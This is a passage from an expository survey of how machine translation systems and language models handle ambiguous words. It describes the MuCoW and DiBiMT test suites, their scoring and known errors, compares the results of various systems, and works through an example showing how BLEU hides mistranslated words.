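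Hand-made lists limited these tests to a few dozen words and two language pairs. Raganato and colleagues automated the whole process to build MuCoW ("multilingual contrastive word sense disambiguation"), a test suite that covers 16 translation directions.

Much like Parida and colleagues for Hindi, they began with a program that estimates which words translate each other in a large body of translated text. They kept source words with at least two translations that each occurred at least ten times. For example, the program matched the German noun *Eingabe* with "input" 177 times and "petition" 21 times, but also with "the" 13 times, which is plainly a mistake.

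Parida and colleagues had used word2vec and K-means to group the translations by meaning. Raganato and colleagues instead used BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary compiled automatically from Wikipedia, the English dictionary WordNet and other sources. Each of its nearly 16 million entries lists words for one meaning in several languages. The researchers kept only translations that BabelNet also gives for the source word, which removed "the". BabelNet has three entries for *Eingabe*: a petition, a factor of production, and data entry. The last two share the word "input", so the researchers merged them, leaving two senses, "petition" and "input".

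Dictionaries of this kind tend to split meanings too finely. Raganato and colleagues therefore gave each entry an embedding and merged entries whose embeddings were similar enough. They chose the similarity threshold after trying several settings and checking 50 German words by hand. The dictionary grouping gave all 50 words at least two senses, but a human annotator found two or more in only 18. Merging by embeddings raised the share of correct sense groups from 33% to 67%, but it reduced the share of true groups that the method found from 48% to 28%. They accepted this because they preferred losing some ambiguous words to including false ones.

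Finally, they picked 20 sentence pairs at random for each sense and replaced the relevant word in the human translation with a word from another sense group. Raganato and colleagues didn't correct these swaps by hand, as the builders of ContraWSD had, because checking them in many languages would have cost too much. They argue that BabelNet filters out some bad swaps, for instance by mostly replacing singular nouns with singular nouns.

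This scoring variant has almost 240,000 sentence pairs in 11 directions, all into English. A clean swap is harder in languages with more inflection, because a new noun may need different endings on the words around it. A separate translation variant has 15,600 sentences in nine directions, five from English and four that also appear in the scoring variant. Here a program searches the system's output for words from the right and wrong sense groups, as in the 2018 test, so this variant can test commercial systems, which do not reveal their probabilities.

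### Results on MuCoW

On MuCoW's scoring variant for German to English, the recurrent network reached 60.5%, the Transformer 67.0% and Edinburgh's 2017 system 68.8%. The same models scored 77.6%, 86.4% and 86.7% on ContraWSD. They rank in the same order on both tests, but their MuCoW scores are 17 to 19 points lower. Some of the 259 German words that MuCoW covers in this direction may be harder, and the errors in its sense groups probably also lowered the scores.

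Raganato and colleagues ran the translation variant on the systems that entered the 2019 news translation competition at WMT. Scherrer, Raganato and Tiedemann repeated the test in *The MUCOW word sense disambiguation test suite at WMT 2020* (2020), using the same sentences in four of the directions. The table gives the precision of the best overall system, which is the number of translations with a word from the right group divided by the number with a word from any listed group. A sense counts as a "subtitle sense" if more than half of its examples come from film subtitles.

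| Direction | 2019: subtitle senses | 2019: other senses | 2019: all | 2020: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Czech | 79.9% | 96.8% | 82.8% | 83.2% |
| English to German | 56.3% | 83.4% | 74.5% | 73.8% |
| German to English | 52.8% | 80.8% | 73.6% | 72.8% |
| English to Russian | 75.1% | 95.6% | 80.1% | 80.5% |

Most entrants had tuned their systems for news, which explains some of the drop on subtitle senses. In the English test sentence "Where did those idiots get all of this pot anyhow?", for example, "pot" means marijuana, a sense that seldom appears in news articles. Scherrer and colleagues found no substantial progress on MuCoW between the two years.

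Both papers also report recall, which they define as correct translations divided by all test sentences. By that definition recall cannot exceed precision, yet the best German-to-English system of 2019 has a recall of 83.0% and a precision of 73.6%. The published recall figures seem to have been calculated with a different formula that leaves out sentences with a wrong word, so precision is safer to compare.

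### Rare senses and noisy sources

A model's errors on rare senses are hard to interpret without knowing how often those senses appeared in its training data. Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020), in *An Evaluation Benchmark for Testing the Word Sense Disambiguation Capabilities*, therefore released training data along with a new version of MuCoW. The new version has 206,395 test sentences in ten translation directions, none from subtitles. They note that the recurrent networks of 2017 did far worse on rare senses in ContraWSD, and they wanted to know whether Transformers did too.

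They sorted the test sentences by how common the word's sense was among that word's training examples. German *Krebs*, for example, means cancer in 98.1% of its training examples and crab in only 1.9%. The table shows F1, which combines precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1.

| Share of the word's training examples with this sense | German to English | English to German | English to French |
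|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| 20–40% | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 40–60% | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 60–80% | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| 80–100% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The models were six-layer Transformers, each trained on at most 4.2 million sentences, about a hundredth of what Post and Junczys-Dowmunt used three years later. The figures describe the systems of 2020, so current language models need a new test. When Raganato and colleagues added training sentences that contained none of the ambiguous words, F1 rose in eight of the ten directions, with the largest gains for rare and moderately common senses. They suggest that the extra text helps a model form more robust representations of words in general.

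They also checked whether a model handles an ambiguous word worse when the tokenizer splits it into several pieces. Splitting made no difference in nearly all translation directions. Misspellings may still cause problems. The tokenizer always splits a correctly spelled rare word the same way, so the model can learn its pieces in training, but a typo may produce pieces that the model has never seen together.

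The origin of the test sentences had a larger effect. Raganato and colleagues had labelled some of their text collections "clean", including European Parliament debates, TED talks and news commentary, and three others "noisy": European Union publications, United Nations documents and automatically collected web pages. Across the languages, F1 was consistently lower on sentences from the noisy collections. Rare senses were more common there, but this is probably not the whole explanation, because the drop was similar in three translation directions where the mix of rare and common senses was much more balanced.

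"Noisy" describes whole collections here, and official documents usually contain few typing errors. But their sentence pairs may be less reliable, because software matches the sentences of the two versions and sometimes pairs the wrong ones. MuCoW takes the correct sense from the human translation, so a wrong match gives the test a wrong answer, and a system that translates the sentence properly fails. The published comparison cannot distinguish the effect of harder sentences from that of wrong answers, and it is weak evidence about how systems handle misspelled input. Measuring that requires tests that add errors to sentences with known translations.

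### DOC-MuCoW and errors in the sense lists

Some sentences in MuCoW may be impossible to translate reliably without the surrounding text. In *Improving Word Sense Disambiguation in Neural Machine Translation with Salient Document Context* (2023), Rippeth, Carpuat and colleagues give the example "I went to the bank after lunch", where "bank" could mean a financial institution (German *Bank*) or a shore (*Ufer*). To test whether context helps, they traced 20,545 of MuCoW's English-to-German sentences back to 3,949 source documents. The resulting set, DOC-MuCoW, covers 206 ambiguous words.

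A model trained on single sentences had a precision of 78.5%. Other models were trained with five or ten keywords from the same document in front of each sentence, and the best of these reached 78.9%. Adding a random sentence from the same document gave 78.3%. Short sentences gained the most from keywords. The small overall gain suggests that most items don't need document context, but the training documents were only rough groups of sentences from related web pages, and better ones might have helped more.

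The sentence-only model was trained on about 47 million sentence pairs. In 2020, Raganato and colleagues trained an English-to-German model on 3 million pairs, and its precision was almost the same, at 78.3%. The two test sets overlap but are not identical, so the comparison is loose. Still, if sixteen times as much training text brings no visible gain, errors in the test may be holding the scores down.

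Some of these errors are easy to find. For "pot" in the sentence "Drain the pasta and return the pasta to the pot", the 2019 test accepts four German words, including *Nachttopf*, a chamber pot. A system can also lose points for a good translation. In an example from Rippeth and colleagues, one of their models translated "target" as *Ziel* in a sentence that begins "Why not pick an easy target". The human translator had written *Opfer*, "victim", and the scoring treats *Ziel* as the "goal" sense. But *Ziel* also means something one aims at, which fits the sentence well.

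Rippeth and colleagues read 50 examples on which their models differed and found that the test very rarely penalised a correct synonym. They argue that such errors affect all systems equally. If so, a large gap between two systems is still meaningful, but the absolute scores are uncertain, and a difference of less than half a point, like the one between their own models, is hard to trust. DiBiMT, a later test, uses translation lists that people have checked.

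## DiBiMT: a hand-checked test of rare word senses, and how language models do on it

Martelli and colleagues built DiBiMT (Disambiguation Biases in Machine Translation) to measure how often translation systems get uncommon word senses right. Each of its 667 English sentences contains one ambiguous word. A system translates the sentence freely, and a program searches the result for words from lists of good and bad translations, much as in the 2018 successor to ContraWSD. People checked these lists by hand for all eight target languages: Bulgarian, Chinese, Dutch, German, Italian, Russian, Slovene and Spanish. An earlier version from 2022 covered five of them.

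### Choosing the sentences and checking the lists

WordNet and the English Wiktionary give example sentences for many word senses. Martelli and colleagues collected these examples, at most one per sense from each dictionary, because each is already listed under the sense it illustrates. For instance, "He poured a shot of whiskey" illustrates "shot" as a small drink of liquor.

A program then filled each sentence's two lists from BabelNet. BabelNet's words for the intended sense went on the good list, and its words for the English word's other senses went on the bad list. The program dropped a sentence if one of its good translations could also express another sense of the English word, for the same reason that Rios and colleagues had dropped *Stelle*.

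Six annotators with experience in translation and word meaning reviewed the remaining 948 sentences and rejected about 30% of them. They kept a sentence only if it was complete, the ambiguous word was not part of an idiom, and the context settled the word's meaning beyond doubt. An attentive human reader can therefore work out the meaning in every item from the text alone, and a text-only model is not at a disadvantage.

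Of the 667 remaining sentences, 350 test a noun and 317 test a verb. On average, the tested word has 10.6 senses, and the sentence uses roughly the fifth most common. Always choosing the most common sense would be right for 12.8% of the sentences, compared with 60.9% on the standard disambiguation test data for English.

The annotators also removed about 60% of the translations that BabelNet had proposed as good, because the words did not fit the sentence, and added so many others that 66% of the final good translations are their own. Bulgarian and Slovene raise these averages, since the annotators rejected more than 90% of BabelNet's proposals in both. In the other six languages they rejected 48% on average, which is still a reason for caution about MuCoW, whose builders took sense groups from BabelNet without a full manual check.

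### From a shot of whiskey to a label

For "shot" in the whiskey sentence, the German good list includes *Gläschen* (a small glass) and *Schlückchen* (a little sip). The bad list includes *Schlag* (a blow) and *Injektion* (an injection). If a system produces *Er goss ein Gläschen Whiskey ein*, the language-processing software Stanza splits the translation into words and reduces each to its dictionary form, or lemma, so that plurals and case endings don't prevent a match. The scoring program then compares the lemmas with the two lists and assigns one of four labels.

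| Label | Words found in the translation | Invented German example |
|---|---|---|
| GOOD | from the good list only | *Er goss ein Gläschen Whiskey ein* |
| BAD | from the bad list only | *Er goss eine Injektion Whiskey ein* |
| UNK | from both lists | any sentence with both *Gläschen* and *Injektion* |
| MISS | from neither list | *Er goss einen Whiskey ein* ("He poured a whiskey") |

The last example is a perfectly good translation. It gets the label MISS because German speakers can leave out the word for the glass.

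Finding the lemmas is difficult because some span several words. German splits some verbs in two, so a translation of "The caravan covered almost 100 miles each day" may have *legte* near the beginning and *zurück* at the end. Together they form *zurücklegen*, but neither half alone would match the list. Martelli and colleagues wrote rules that rejoin such verbs, and others for reflexive verbs in German, Italian and Spanish. If a good expression of several words contains a single word from the bad list, the program counts only the longer expression. After these corrections, only 1.15% of translations get the label UNK.

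### Measuring accuracy and drift

The main score ignores the labels UNK and MISS:

accuracy = GOOD / (GOOD + BAD)

Sense Frequency Influence (SFI) gives more weight to rare senses:

SFI = Σ *μ* · GOOD*_μ* / Σ *μ* · (GOOD*_μ* + BAD*_μ*)

*μ* is the rank of the tested sense among all the senses of the word, with 1 for the most common. GOOD*_μ* and BAD*_μ* count the good and bad translations of sentences whose tested sense has that rank, and both sums run over all ranks. A sentence that tests a word's ninth most common sense counts nine times as much as one that tests the most common sense.

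If a system correctly translates all four sentences with rank 1 but only one of four with rank 9, its accuracy is 5/8, or 62.5%. Its SFI is (4 × 1 + 1 × 9) / (4 × 1 + 4 × 9), or 13/40, which is 32.5%. A third score, Polysemy Degree Importance, is calculated the same way but weights each sentence by the word's number of senses.

The ranks come from WordNet, which orders senses by their frequency in SemCor, a hand-labelled collection of news text from the 1960s. Martelli and colleagues preferred ranks to the frequencies themselves because SemCor has too few examples of rare senses for reliable counts. Some ranks are probably out of date.

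Two further measures show how often systems wrongly choose a more frequent sense of a word. For each BAD translation, the program looks up which sense of the English word it expresses. MFS is the share of BAD translations that express the word's most frequent sense. MFS+ is the share that express any sense more frequent than the correct one. If the correct sense ranks sixth and the system chooses the third, the error counts towards MFS+ but not MFS.

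Across all the systems, MFS averages 51% and MFS+ averages 76%. If systems chose wrong senses at random, MFS+ would be a little under 50%, because about 4.4 of the 9.6 wrong senses of an average item are more common than the correct one. Part of the excess comes from the scoring program, which assumes the most common sense when a wrong translation fits several. Most of the excess is probably a real tendency to fall back on common senses. GPT-4, the most accurate system, has an MFS of 51% and an MFS+ of 73%, so it makes the same kind of errors as the others.

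For example, many systems translated "call" in "The ship will call in Honolulu tomorrow" with a verb for telephoning or naming. In a sentence about a cashier "checking out" a customer's apples, most systems wrote that she was inspecting them.

### Results by system and language

Martelli and colleagues tested 22 systems. The oldest, such as Meta's multilingual translation model M2M100, date from about 2020, and the newest, such as Google's Gemma 2, from 2024. The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions are from June 2023. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of a selection of these systems.

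| System | German | Spanish | Italian | Russian | Chinese | Bulgarian | Dutch | Slovene | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 77 | 70 | 72 | 80 | 71 | 64 | 63 | 72 | 71.1 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 75 | 66 | 73 | 83 | 69 | 65 | 61 | 67 | 69.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 74 | 66 | 69 | 75 | 67 | 57 | 61 | 68 | 67.3 |
| DeepL | 82 | 65 | 71 | 74 | 56 | 63 | 52 | 63 | 65.7 |
| TowerInstruct, 7 billion | 70 | 65 | 67 | 72 | 58 | 44 | 57 | 51 | 60.6 |
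| NLLB, 3.3 billion | 64 | 56 | 64 | 67 | 47 | 54 | 49 | 62 | 57.8 |
| Google Translate | 62 | 57 | 58 | 68 | 57 | 51 | 45 | 56 | 56.9 |
| OPUS-MT, one model per language | 35 | 37 | 37 | 41 | 34 | 36 | 31 | not available | 36.0 |
| M2M100, 418 million | 26 | 28 | 27 | 32 | 20 | 23 | 19 | 32 | 25.8 |

The top three systems are all general language models. Martelli and colleagues suggest that rare senses are too scarce in parallel text, and that language models learn them from the much larger amount of text in a single language. Their results fit this idea but don't test it directly, because the systems also differ in size and design.

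Some general language models score well below NLLB, though. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model reached 48.3%, and the smallest Gemma model, with 2 billion parameters, reached 40.5%. Further training on translation helps. TowerInstruct, which is based on Llama 2, is 14.5 points more accurate than Llama 2. Its extra training did not include Bulgarian or Slovene, its two weakest languages.

Dutch has the lowest average over all systems, at 39%, even though plenty of Dutch translations exist to train on. Russian has the highest, at 57%. Comparisons between languages are rough because different annotators wrote the lists for different languages. GPT-4's accuracy in one language is measured on about 490 matched translations, which gives a standard error of about two percentage points, so its 1.3-point lead over Gemma 2 could easily be due to chance.

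### What happens to translations without a match

The accuracy figures leave out translations labelled MISS, which make up 38% of a system's output on average. The rate varies from about 15% for DeepL to 63% for the smallest Gemma model. The share of all 667 sentences that received each label can be calculated from the published accuracy, MISS and UNK rates.

| System | GOOD | BAD | MISS | Published accuracy |
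|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepL | 55% | 28% | 15% | 65.7% |
| GPT-4 | 52% | 21% | 25% | 71.1% |
| Google Translate | 47% | 36% | 16% | 56.9% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 44% | 18% | 37% | 69.8% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 15% | 21% | 63% | 40.5% |

More of DeepL's translations than GPT-4's contain a word from the good list, although DeepL's published accuracy is lower. Counting every unmatched translation as wrong would give DeepL 55% and GPT-4 52%, while counting them all as right would give DeepL 70% and GPT-4 77%.

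There is good evidence that many of the unmatched translations are right. Martelli and colleagues had annotators read those from seven systems, including DeepL and Google Translate, and add the words they found to the good or bad list. This raised the share of DeepL's German translations labelled GOOD from under 30% to about 77%, while the share labelled BAD fell. Nearly all the translations that the program had failed to recognise must therefore have been acceptable.

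The annotators had no time to do the same for NLLB or the language models. Martelli and colleagues argue that this did not bias the test, because the longer lists raised the accuracy of both groups by a similar amount. The gain was 18.5 points for the systems whose output the annotators had read and 20.1 points for the rest. But the language models still have more unmatched translations, presumably including correct wordings that no annotator had seen.

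Other unmatched translations are plain failures. The small Gemma model refused to translate "He got life for killing the guard" into German because the sentence was violent. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini left out "bag" from a sentence about trousers that bag at the knees. GPT-4 translated "laps" in "The dog's laps were warm and wet" as the Italian word for paws, which is not a sense of "lap". The lists of bad translations began with BabelNet's words for real senses of the English word, so they catch invented meanings only where an annotator has added them. Leaving out MISS therefore removes some of the worst errors from the score, which makes weak systems look better than they are.

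The ranking depends on how many unmatched translations are right. If the proportion is the same for both systems being compared, GPT-4 beats DeepL when more than about 30% are right, and Gemma 2 does when more than about 54% are, so Gemma 2's position is less secure. Both thresholds look easy to meet given what the annotators found in DeepL's output, but nobody has checked the language models' translations in the same way.

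### Rare senses, and nouns against verbs

On average, accuracy is 34.5 points lower when a sentence uses a sense ranked about ninth or lower in frequency than when it uses the word's most common sense. It is also 22.6 points lower for words with 14 or more senses than for words with fewer than six. The two effects overlap, since only a word with many senses can have a ninth most common one.

The ten best systems handle words with many senses better than the others do, losing 17.2 points between the two groups of words while the remaining systems lose 27.0. For rare senses, the losses of good and weak systems differ by only about 5 points. Martelli and colleagues conclude that rarity is the hardest problem and that all systems struggle with it to a similar degree.

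Their SFI scores qualify this a little. The average system's SFI is 9.6 points below its accuracy and DeepL's is 11.0 points below, but GPT-4's is only 6.7 points below, at 64.4%. Some weak systems have an equally small gap, but only because their accuracy is already low. GPT-4 therefore seems to handle rare senses, as well as common ones, better than DeepL does.

Average accuracy is almost the same for nouns (47.8%) and verbs (48.8%). This comparison is weak because 45% of the verb translations are unmatched, against 33% of the noun translations. When systems choose a wrong sense, it is the word's most common sense in 55% of cases for nouns and 45% for verbs. Verbs tend to have more senses, so there are more common but wrong ones to choose from. GPT-4 is somewhat more accurate on verbs (73.6%) than on nouns (69.0%).

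### Model size and the candidates a model rejects

Within a model family, larger versions do better. NLLB rises from 40.6% with 0.6 billion parameters to 51.3% with 1.3 billion and 57.8% with 3.3 billion. M2M100 rises from 25.8% to 31.8% when its size triples. Size is a poor predictor of score across different families. The small OPUS-MT models, with about 74 million parameters each, beat both versions of M2M100. Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, scores 23 points higher than the original Gemma, with 7 billion.

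Martelli and colleagues propose that models covering many languages have less capacity left for rare senses, an effect they call budgeting. They compared the OPUS-MT models for single languages with a multilingual model of the same design and about the same size. The multilingual model did worse in every language, scoring 21.1% against 34.9% in German and 9.8% against 34.5% in Chinese, which supports the idea for a small model. NLLB is also multilingual but does much better than either, so enough capacity and good training data can evidently make up for this effect.

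Another experiment tested where in the models the errors arise. Dedicated translation models have an encoder, which turns the source sentence into lists of numbers, and a decoder, which generates the translation from them. Martelli and colleagues froze the encoders of ten models and trained a small classifier to identify the sense of the ambiguous word from the encoder's output alone. The classifier's accuracy had a correlation of 0.95 with the full model's translation accuracy. Models that translate ambiguous words badly therefore seem not to distinguish the senses clearly in the encoder's output.

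The researchers also trained the same classifier on BERT, a 2018 language model that cannot translate. It picked the right sense in 46.7% of the sentences, compared with 30% and 33% for the encoders of the two M2M100 models. Only the larger NLLB encoders matched or beat BERT, scoring up to 53.3%. BERT was trained to fill in missing words in ordinary text, which seems to have taught it to tell senses apart better than translation taught most of these models.

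Some models produce the right word but leave it out of the final translation. Translation models usually use beam search, which keeps a set number of partial translations, called the beam size, and extends the most probable ones. Martelli and colleagues raised the beam size from 1 to 100 in nine models, and the accuracy of the final translation hardly changed. It went from 35.0% to 35.8% for OPUS-MT and from 52.4% to 54.0% for a 1.3-billion-parameter NLLB model.

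The researchers then looked at all 100 translations of each sentence and counted the sentence as correct if any of them contained a good word. By this measure, OPUS-MT reached 57.3% and the NLLB model 68.2%. For many sentences, the right word was among the candidates, but the model gave a higher probability to a translation with the wrong one. This measure is generous, because a model that produces 100 translations will sometimes include the right word by chance. The results still show that a longer search alone does not remove the preference for common senses.

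### Language models with examples and extra training

Iyer, Chen and Birch (2023), in *Towards Effective Disambiguation for Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, ran an earlier comparison on the five-language version of DiBiMT. They prompted open language models with a few example translations followed by the test sentence. One of the models was BLOOMZ, a 176-billion-parameter model whose training text deliberately included Spanish and Chinese but not Italian, German or Russian.

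In "The horse had a blaze between its eyes", BLOOMZ translated "blaze" into Chinese as a white line, while DeepL translated it as a flame. BLOOMZ scored 68.6% on DiBiMT in Spanish with five examples and 66.6% in Chinese with one, while DeepL scored 63.9% and 58.4% in July 2023. In Italian, BLOOMZ stayed below 50% and DeepL scored 65.5%. A language model apparently needs a lot of text in the target language before it can use what it has learned about English word senses.

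Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, given five examples in the prompt, averaged 59.2% over the five languages, slightly above Google Translate (58.0%) but below the largest NLLB model (62.5%) and DeepL (66.4%). These percentages are not comparable with those of the newer DiBiMT, because the lists have changed. For example, OPUS-MT averages 29.7% over the same five languages on the older lists and 37.0% on the newer ones.

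Iyer and colleagues then tried two ways to improve the models. In the first, a separate disambiguation program identified the senses of the words in the test sentence and picked out the most ambiguous word. The researchers searched 1.8 million sentence pairs from the European Parliament for pairs that used that word sense, and put up to five of them in the prompt. In the second, they fine-tuned models on 100,000 sentence pairs from the same source, half containing words with very many senses and half containing very rare senses.

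The two methods raised accuracy by up to 15 points, and the improved models matched or beat DeepL and NLLB in four of the five languages. The examples in the first method usually contain a suitable translation of the difficult word. An improvement from this method therefore shows that the model can use such help, but it is weaker evidence that the model could have worked out the sense alone.

### Ambiguity between subject areas

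Some words change meaning with the subject of the text. English "power" usually becomes *quanli* (authority) in a Chinese legal text and *nengliang* (energy) in a scientific one. In *DMDTEval*, Man, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models make this distinction. They automatically matched words with their translations in texts from five areas, such as law and science, and listed those whose translations differed between areas. They then marked these words by hand in the test sentences, which gave 2,801 marked words for English to Chinese and 1,347 for German to English.

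Their disambiguation accuracy is the share of marked words that a model translates with the meaning appropriate to the area. They report it for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The table gives the results for several wordings of the request.

| Request to the model | English to Chinese | German to English |
|---|---|---|
| Translate the sentence | 41.5% | 54.1% |
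| The same, naming the subject area | 44.6% | 58.5% |
| Read the sentence, then translate it | 45.6% | 57.7% |
| The same, naming the subject area | 46.5% | 59.2% |
| Work out the subject area, then translate | 36.7% | 46.5% |

Naming the subject area in the plain request adds 3 to 4 points. Asking the model to infer the area instead lowers the score by about 9 to 11 points compared with the simple two-step request, perhaps because a wrong guess about the area leads to a wrong translation. More than half of the English words are still marked wrong when the model is given the area, so missing information about the subject can't explain most of the errors.

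The scoring probably explains some of them. In one example, Qwen translates "system" in "Managed under the government system" as *xitong*, but Man and colleagues count only *tixi* as correct. Both words mean "system" and differ more in usage than in meaning. When they had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, judge the ambiguous words instead, the plain request scored 55.2% for English to Chinese, about 14 points higher than with their own measure. The comparison between requests is therefore more informative than the absolute scores.

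### Evidence on newer models

No study named in this section gives a DiBiMT score for a model released after 2024, and none uses a word-sense test suite from the WMT competitions of 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear how well the strongest models of 2026 translate rare senses in general. They would probably beat GPT-4's 71.1%, since accuracy rose steeply between the systems of 2020 and those of 2024. Testing them would also require more hand-checking, because a strong model is likely to find good translations that are on neither list. Martelli and colleagues report no score for human translators, so it is also unknown how close to 100% a careful translator would come.

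Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026) tested a related ability in *WiC is Not WSD*. They gave open language models an English sentence and a short list of possible senses for one word, and asked which sense fitted. The test has 33,566 sentences but covers only 20 words, with 53 clearly different senses between them. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters chose correctly in 97.0% of cases when it explained its reasoning first. The weakest result was 68.8%, from Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model without an explanation. The same model reached 89.2% when it gave an explanation.

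Two of these models also appear in the DiBiMT results. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scores 90.1% when it picks from the list with an explanation and 83.3% without one, but only 55.5% on DiBiMT. The Mistral model scores 48.3% on DiBiMT. Differences between the tests could explain this gap. DiBiMT uses rarer senses of words that have many more senses, gives systems no list of options, and requires them to know the right word in another language. High scores on choosing a sense in English are therefore a poor guide to translation.

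Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the models could tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, using WordNet's fine sense distinctions. The best score was about 80%. Many of the apparent errors arose because the models divided senses differently from the annotators. In one example, a model separated a social club from a committee-like club, while the annotators treated both as organised groups. DiBiMT also uses WordNet's fine senses, but this problem affects it less because a translation counts as wrong only if its word does not suit the sentence.

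Two studies test newer models for a bias towards familiar meanings. Badanin, Dzenhaliou and Schlag (2026), in *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs*, translated 100 English words with many senses into nine languages, then asked 16 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, for five meanings of each translated word. Some models listed "something that fastens", a meaning of the English "tie", for the French *cravate* (necktie). Another model checked the answers against dictionaries and rejected between 20% and 41% of them, depending on the model tested. Many words don't have five meanings, so the models had to invent some, and the rates are useful only for comparing models.

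*Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) used 2,414 Chinese sentences that have more than one possible reading, mostly because of their grammar. The models tested tended to translate the dominant reading, and larger or newer models were not reliably better at noticing the ambiguity. This result does not carry over directly to DiBiMT, whose sentences have only one sensible reading. It is more relevant to visually dependent captions, where a model that overlooks the second reading has no reason to look for further evidence. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026) examines a related problem, where a word's context conflicts with what a language model has learned about its translation. Its tests include DeepSeek LLM, a Chinese model from 2023.

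The *Last Translation Benchmark*, by Zouhar and colleagues, gives individual examples of failures by leading models of 2026. One example is the sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record". Google Translate, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol all translated "nurses" into Czech with forms of *sestra*, which implies that the nurses are women. The human translator used a word for male health workers.

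A reader can infer the record holder's gender from the word "men's". The example concerns gender more than word sense, but the error resembles those in DiBiMT, where models also choose the most common translation despite a clue elsewhere in the sentence. Since the example comes from a benchmark made up of failures, it shows that strong models still make such errors but not how often.

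## How an average BLEU score hides mistranslated words

A program scores a system on DiBiMT by checking one word in each sentence. BLEU, which Kishore Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002, scores the wording of a whole test set. One badly mistranslated word barely lowers that score, and a harmless synonym lowers it just as much.

### The formula

Suppose a German sentence contains *Schlange* ("snake" or "line"), and its English reference translation is "After the rain stopped, the line outside the small bakery on the corner grew longer and nobody wanted to leave." The reference has 20 words. (BLEU programs usually count punctuation marks too, but the examples here leave them out.) The formula is

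BLEU = 100 · BP · (*p*₁ · *p*₂ · *p*₃ · *p*₄)^(1/4)

Each *pₙ* is a precision, the share of the *n*-word sequences in the system's translation that also occur in the reference. Single words (*p*₁) mostly reflect word choice, while longer sequences, up to four words (*p*₄), also reflect word order.

The precisions are "clipped", which means that a sequence counts as a match at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. Without this rule, a system that wrote only the word "the" twenty times would have a *p*₁ of 100%. The reference contains "the" four times, so the clipped value is 4/20, or 20%.

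Multiplying the four precisions and taking the fourth root gives their geometric mean. Unlike an ordinary average, it is zero if any of the four is zero, so a system can't make up for very poor word order by choosing the right words. A single sentence often has no four-word match, which is one reason BLEU programs add up the matches over the whole test set before dividing.

BP is the brevity penalty. Without it, a system could raise its score by leaving out everything difficult. The penalty equals 1 if the system's output is at least as long as the reference, and otherwise e^(1 − *r*/*c*), where *r* and *c* are the lengths of the reference and the output. A system that wrote only "After the rain stopped" would have four perfect precisions, but with *r* = 20 and *c* = 4 the penalty is e^(−4), or 0.018, and BLEU is 1.8.

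### One wrong word in twenty

Suppose a system reproduces the reference exactly, except that it writes "snake" instead of "line". Every word sequence that contains "snake" then fails to match the reference.

| Sequence length | Sequences in the translation | Broken by the changed word | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 20 | 1 | 19/20 |
| 2 words | 19 | 2 | 17/19 |
| 3 words | 18 | 3 | 15/18 |
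| 4 words | 17 | 4 | 13/17 |

The product of the precisions is 0.542 and its fourth root is 0.858, so BLEU is 85.8. If the system had written "queue", a good translation, the same sequences would have failed to match the reference and the score would also be 85.8. The score depends more on the word's position than on its meaning. If the first word of the sentence is changed instead, only one sequence of each length fails to match, and BLEU is 94.6.

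In a test set of 1,000 such sentences, a system might make 20 errors like "snake" and translate everything else perfectly. It would match 19,980 of 20,000 single words and 16,920 of 17,000 four-word sequences. Its BLEU score would be 99.7, so 20 seriously wrong sentences would lower the score by about 0.3 points. Real systems score far below 100 because they differ from the reference in many other places. For a system with a BLEU score of 35, the same proportional loss would be only about 0.1 points.

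### Why a challenge subset solves only part of the problem

The loss is small because difficult ambiguous words are rare in the sample. BLEU also gives every word the same weight, and with a single reference it counts a valid synonym as a mismatch. Calculating BLEU only on sentences that contain a difficult word solves the problem of rarity, but BLEU still weights all words equally and counts valid synonyms as mismatches. The table shows three translations of the *Schlange* sentence that such a subset might contain.

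| Difference from the reference | Is the meaning right? | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| "snake" for "line" | no | 85.8 |
| "queue" for "line" | yes | 85.8 |
| "ended" for "stopped" and "little" for "small" | yes | 70.8 |

If every sentence in the subset followed this pattern, a system that mistranslated all the ambiguous words could score 15 points higher than one that translated them all correctly. BLEU allows several references per sentence, and "queue" would match if one of the translators had used it. But human translations are expensive, and most test sets have only one reference per sentence.

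Sentence length alone can produce a difference in BLEU between a challenge subset and ordinary sentences, so the difference does not reliably measure how much harder the challenge subset is. In each row of the next table, every sentence has one wrong word in the middle and otherwise matches its reference. If the wrong word is always the ambiguous one, disambiguation accuracy is 0% in every row.

| Words per sentence | BLEU |
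|---|---|
| 7 | 0 |
| 10 | 65.8 |
| 20 | 85.8 |
| 30 | 91.0 |

A 7-word sentence whose only error is its middle word scores zero because every four-word sequence in it contains that word. One error lowers BLEU more in a shorter sentence, partly because it makes up a larger share of the words, but length matters even when that share is the same. With one wrong word in every ten, BLEU is 65.8 for 10-word sentences and 70.8 for 20-word sentences whose two errors are well apart.

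References differ too. Translators who correct machine output probably keep more of its wording than those who start from scratch, so systems will match their references more often. For these reasons, a gap in BLEU between the Hindi challenge captions and the random test captions would not show which set is harder. Comparing two systems on the same subset is safer because the references and sentence lengths are the same. But BLEU can still rank the systems differently from disambiguation accuracy, as it does on VIDA, a set of ambiguous sentences with pictures.

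### Do standard tests register disambiguation errors?

Martelli and colleagues tested whether systems that do well on DiBiMT also score highly in a standard evaluation. They had several of their systems translate two widely used test sets. One was part of Flores-200, a collection of 3,001 sentences from Wikimedia sites such as Wikinews, which professionals translated into 200 languages. The other was Medline-2022, which contains abstracts of biomedical papers and covers five of DiBiMT's eight languages.

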